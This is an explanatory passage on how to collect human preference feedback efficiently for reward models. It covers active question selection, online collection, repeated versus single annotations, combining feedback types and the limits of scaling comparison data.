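### Learning what the policy needs

A question that greatly improves the reward model may still not improve the policy. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared several rules for choosing two replies out of 100 candidates. One rule, infomax, picks the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the ensemble. It did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining the scores of replies already known to be poor.

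The best rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws one reward model at random from the ensemble and picks the reply that model scores highest, then repeats the draw until it gets a different reply. Both replies therefore have some chance of being the best. This rule needed about a tenth as many answers to match what random selection achieved with 30,000.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, apply the same idea to simulated robots with three filters:

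1. The program favours movements that the current policy is likely to produce.
2. It discards comparisons on which all the reward models agree, and ranks the others by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability.
3. It groups similar comparisons and asks about one from each group.

In a door-opening task, DUO needed about 2,760 answers, while competing methods used nearly their whole budget (5,000 answers according to the paper's text, 4,000 according to its figure) to reach a similar success rate. DUO also learned better behaviour in most of the other tasks. In a test with one person, who gave 150 answers per method, the robot trained with DUO stood and waved its leg in all ten trials, while the one trained with the older method hardly stood up. This result is encouraging, but the person already knew the task.

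Most of these robot experiments used simulated teachers who always picked the movement with the higher reward. Such teachers answer close calls as accurately as other questions, so the experiments don't show the main disadvantage of asking about close calls. Feng and colleagues note that earlier work with simulated teachers had found little difference between choosing questions by total uncertainty and choosing them by ensemble disagreement.

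### Online collection in 2026

A developer can also update the policy while feedback is coming in, so that people judge its latest replies. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did this with a 9-billion-parameter language model, updating both the policy and the reward model after every 64 answers. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 replies and infomax selected the pair to compare. With fewer than 20,000 answers, the policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000.

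Several changes together produced this tenfold saving. Updating online beat the usual method even without choosing questions, and a small adjustment to the training signal stopped the policy from collapsing partway through training. Infomax may have worked better than in 2024 because the policy wrote fewer poor replies as it improved, so fewer questions were wasted on them. The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving with a million answers, but this comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

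In both this paper and the one by Dwaracherla and colleagues, a larger reward model supplied the feedback and also judged the final policy. If that model overrated long replies, a policy that learned to write them would have counted as a success. The savings therefore show how quickly a policy can learn a fixed judge's preferences, and they may differ with real people.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO. The paper attributes this to the variety of replies the policy already produces, and to pretraining, in which models have already learned much of what the feedback would teach them. It tested only one selection rule and only small models. Asghari and colleagues had found that methods without a separate reward model were not competitive. DPO also has no separate reward model, so the two results may differ because of the training method.

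### Large gaps or close calls

Researchers disagree about whether to collect feedback on pairs of replies with large or small predicted reward differences. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) favour large differences. They collected candidate replies from 30 language models and selected pairs in which one reply could plausibly be much better than the other. The resulting data matched or beat standard data sets with as little as a sixth of the annotations. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends choosing pairs with small predicted differences and using more of the annotation budget in early rounds. Neither paper used human annotators for its main experiments.

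The linear reward model from earlier shows why both can be right. Suppose one unit of accuracy adds 0.85 to the reward. Comparing two replies that differ by a tenth of a unit, which are nearly tied, adds only 0.0025 to the information about the weight on accuracy. A difference of one unit adds 0.21. The most informative difference is about 2.8 units, where Δ is about 2.4 and the comparison adds 0.61. People then pick the more accurate reply 92% of the time, so the best question about this weight is fairly easy. Still larger differences add less information because the answer is too predictable.

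But a small Δ can also arise when large differences cancel out. A choice between a short correct reply and a long wrong one may be close, yet still provide a lot of information about how people trade accuracy against length. A rule based only on the predicted Δ can't distinguish this pair from two near-copies.

Close calls may also take people longer to judge. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* assumes every annotation costs the same, but acknowledges that actual costs vary.

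### One answer each or five

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 answers. They could collect one answer to each of 1,000 comparisons, or five answers to each of 200. If each answer has a 70% chance of picking the better reply, a majority of five picks it 84% of the time. The second plan gives more reliable labels, but only a fifth as many.

If the developer keeps all five answers, each adds as much information about its own pair's Δ as an answer to a new pair would about that pair's Δ. Keeping only the majority answer discards about 46% of that information, so the 200 labels carry about as much information as 540 single answers. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the majority labels is also fitted to the 84% as if it were the probability of a single choice, so it estimates Δ as 1.64 instead of 0.85.

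New pairs have a further advantage because pairs differ from each other. In the earlier example, where two answers disagreed on 30% of pairs, the variance was 0.15 within pairs and 0.10 between them. With these variances, 1,000 answers give the average choice rate a standard error of 1.6 percentage points if each answer is on a different pair, and 2.5 if 200 pairs are answered five times each.

Repeats become worthwhile when new pairs are expensive to produce. If producing a pair costs c times as much as getting one answer, the most precise plan for a fixed budget uses about

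answers per pair = √(c × variance within pairs / variance between pairs)

This gives 1.2 answers per pair when a pair costs the same as an answer, and 3.9 when a pair costs ten times as much, as it might for a long robot experiment. Language models write replies almost for free, so one answer per pair is usually best for training their reward models.

Experiments on classification mostly agree with this. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly when examples are cheap and annotators are accurate enough. In *ActiveLab* (2023), relabelling helped more as the simulated annotators' error rate rose, and it seemed vital above 20%. That threshold doesn't apply directly to preferences, because an annotator who chooses the less preferred reply hasn't necessarily made a mistake. *Drawing the Same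 Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), which studied locating objects in images, found that repeated labels justified their cost only when the training method modelled several annotators.

A developer can also repeat only some questions. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) gives an example with three items and enough money for one more label. The first item has two positive labels, the second has one positive and one negative, and the third has one positive. If all rates of positive answers were equally likely beforehand for each item, another label on the second item raises the chance of correctly identifying its majority answer from 50% to 69%. Another label on either of the other items leaves the expected accuracy unchanged.

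This rule suits a developer who needs to know the majority on every item. For a reward model, it can waste money on close calls, where getting the majority wrong does little harm. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) instead uses a neural network to find labels that are probably wrong, and argues that asking the same annotator again can work nearly as well as hiring several. Asking again helps correct occasional slips, but not errors the annotator makes consistently.

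### Combining several kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (2026) learns a single reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, rankings and stops, where a person halts the system. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, a formula for how probable the feedback is if a given reward function is the true one. The method multiplies these together:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood of the demonstrations × likelihood of the comparisons × …

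The likelihoods determine how much each kind of feedback counts, so the developer doesn't have to set the weights by hand. Because computing the exact posterior is intractable, the method trains one neural network to approximate it from the feedback and others to predict each kind of feedback from the reward.

Adding a second kind of feedback can reduce uncertainty far more than collecting more of the first kind. The 1,000 comparisons in which the more accurate reply was always longer left the accuracy and length weights each with a variance of 0.5. If separate ratings then measure the value of length with a standard error of 0.2, the variance of both weights falls to about 0.04, even though nobody rated accuracy. Another 1,000 comparisons of the original kind would have left both variances at about 0.5.

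On a range of control tasks, the combined posterior outperformed those learned from any single kind of feedback, and the resulting policies performed better when the environment changed. The estimated uncertainty also helped show where feedback was scarce or contradictory. The formula assumes that all the feedback reflects the same reward and that each likelihood is correct. If raters overvalue length and the likelihood for ratings doesn't account for this, combining ratings with comparisons will make the reward model more confident in the wrong weights.

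### What millions of comparisons have achieved

Some developers have simply collected far more data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built 15 million comparisons from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They used them to train reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and measured the loss on three types of test as the training data grew:

| Type of test | What the reward model has to do | Effect of more data |
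|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spot planted errors and well-written but irrelevant replies | Loss fell steadily at every model size |
| Objective | Pick the correct answer in mathematics, coding and similar tasks | Loss fell consistently for the largest model, on some tests for the 7-billion model, and on none for the smallest |
| Subjective | Predict the preferences of crowdworkers, experts or GPT-4 | Loss soon levelled off or rose |

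More data also reduced the reward models' bias towards longer replies. Voters on the website tended to prefer longer replies, but the models initially favoured length even more than the voters did. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where voters preferred the longer reply and 57% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second rose. The models' excess preference for length was epistemic error, which further comparisons reduced, but those comparisons couldn't show whether the voters' own preference for length was a mistake.

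The quality of additional data also matters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the Skywork reward models and their 26 million comparisons, reports an experiment with an earlier collection of 16 million. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set barely improved performance. When people and AI models checked and filtered the data first, performance rose steadily as the set grew.

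Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project for about nine months and judged 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. They judged roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs in total, less than half a percent of the 26 million in the collection. Most of the collection therefore doesn't count as new human evidence, although human judgements guided its selection.

### Why accuracy stops improving

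When a reward model's accuracy on a preference test stops improving, it may have reached the limit set by noisy answers. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%. At that level, even a perfect reward model could predict at most 72% to 85% of single answers, by the earlier calculation for repeated answers. The limit is lower if some pairs are clearer than others.

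Noise doesn't fully explain the WorldPM plateau. On a test of crowdworkers' preferences, Wang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model scored 64.8% after training on about 7,000 expert comparisons without the StackExchange data, and 68.1% after training on a different set of 800,000 comparisons. So the mid-sixties wasn't the limit for that test, and training data closer to what it measured could still improve accuracy.

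Wang and colleagues suspect that a conflict over style helps explain why their reward models didn't improve on subjective tests with more data. As training continued, the models relied less on length and formatting, which the crowdworkers and GPT-4 still rewarded. Adjusting the scores for style made the largest model look better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but it didn't make either improve with more data. Style also made little difference on the expert-labelled test, where the loss levelled off too. Style can therefore be only part of the explanation, and other differences between what StackExchange voters and annotators value may be another part.

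The measured benefit of more data depends on the test. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 256 replies from a language model, and had AI judges score the picks on two benchmarks. With the largest reward model, the AlpacaEval score peaked after 0.6 million training comparisons, while the Arena-Hard score kept improving until about 10 million. Arena-Hard's judge is instructed to value concise answers, but AlpacaEval's isn't, and AlpacaEval scores rose with length unless the researchers corrected for it. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have stopped collecting data at 0.6 million comparisons and missed the later gains on Arena-Hard.

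When a reward model stops improving, a developer could spend a small part of the budget on the test before buying more comparisons. Repeated answers to the same pairs, along with pairs that have known correct answers, can help separate noise, disagreement and shared errors. If the model still scores well below the limit set by noise, new comparisons are worth trying, preferably from the people and kinds of replies the test is meant to represent.
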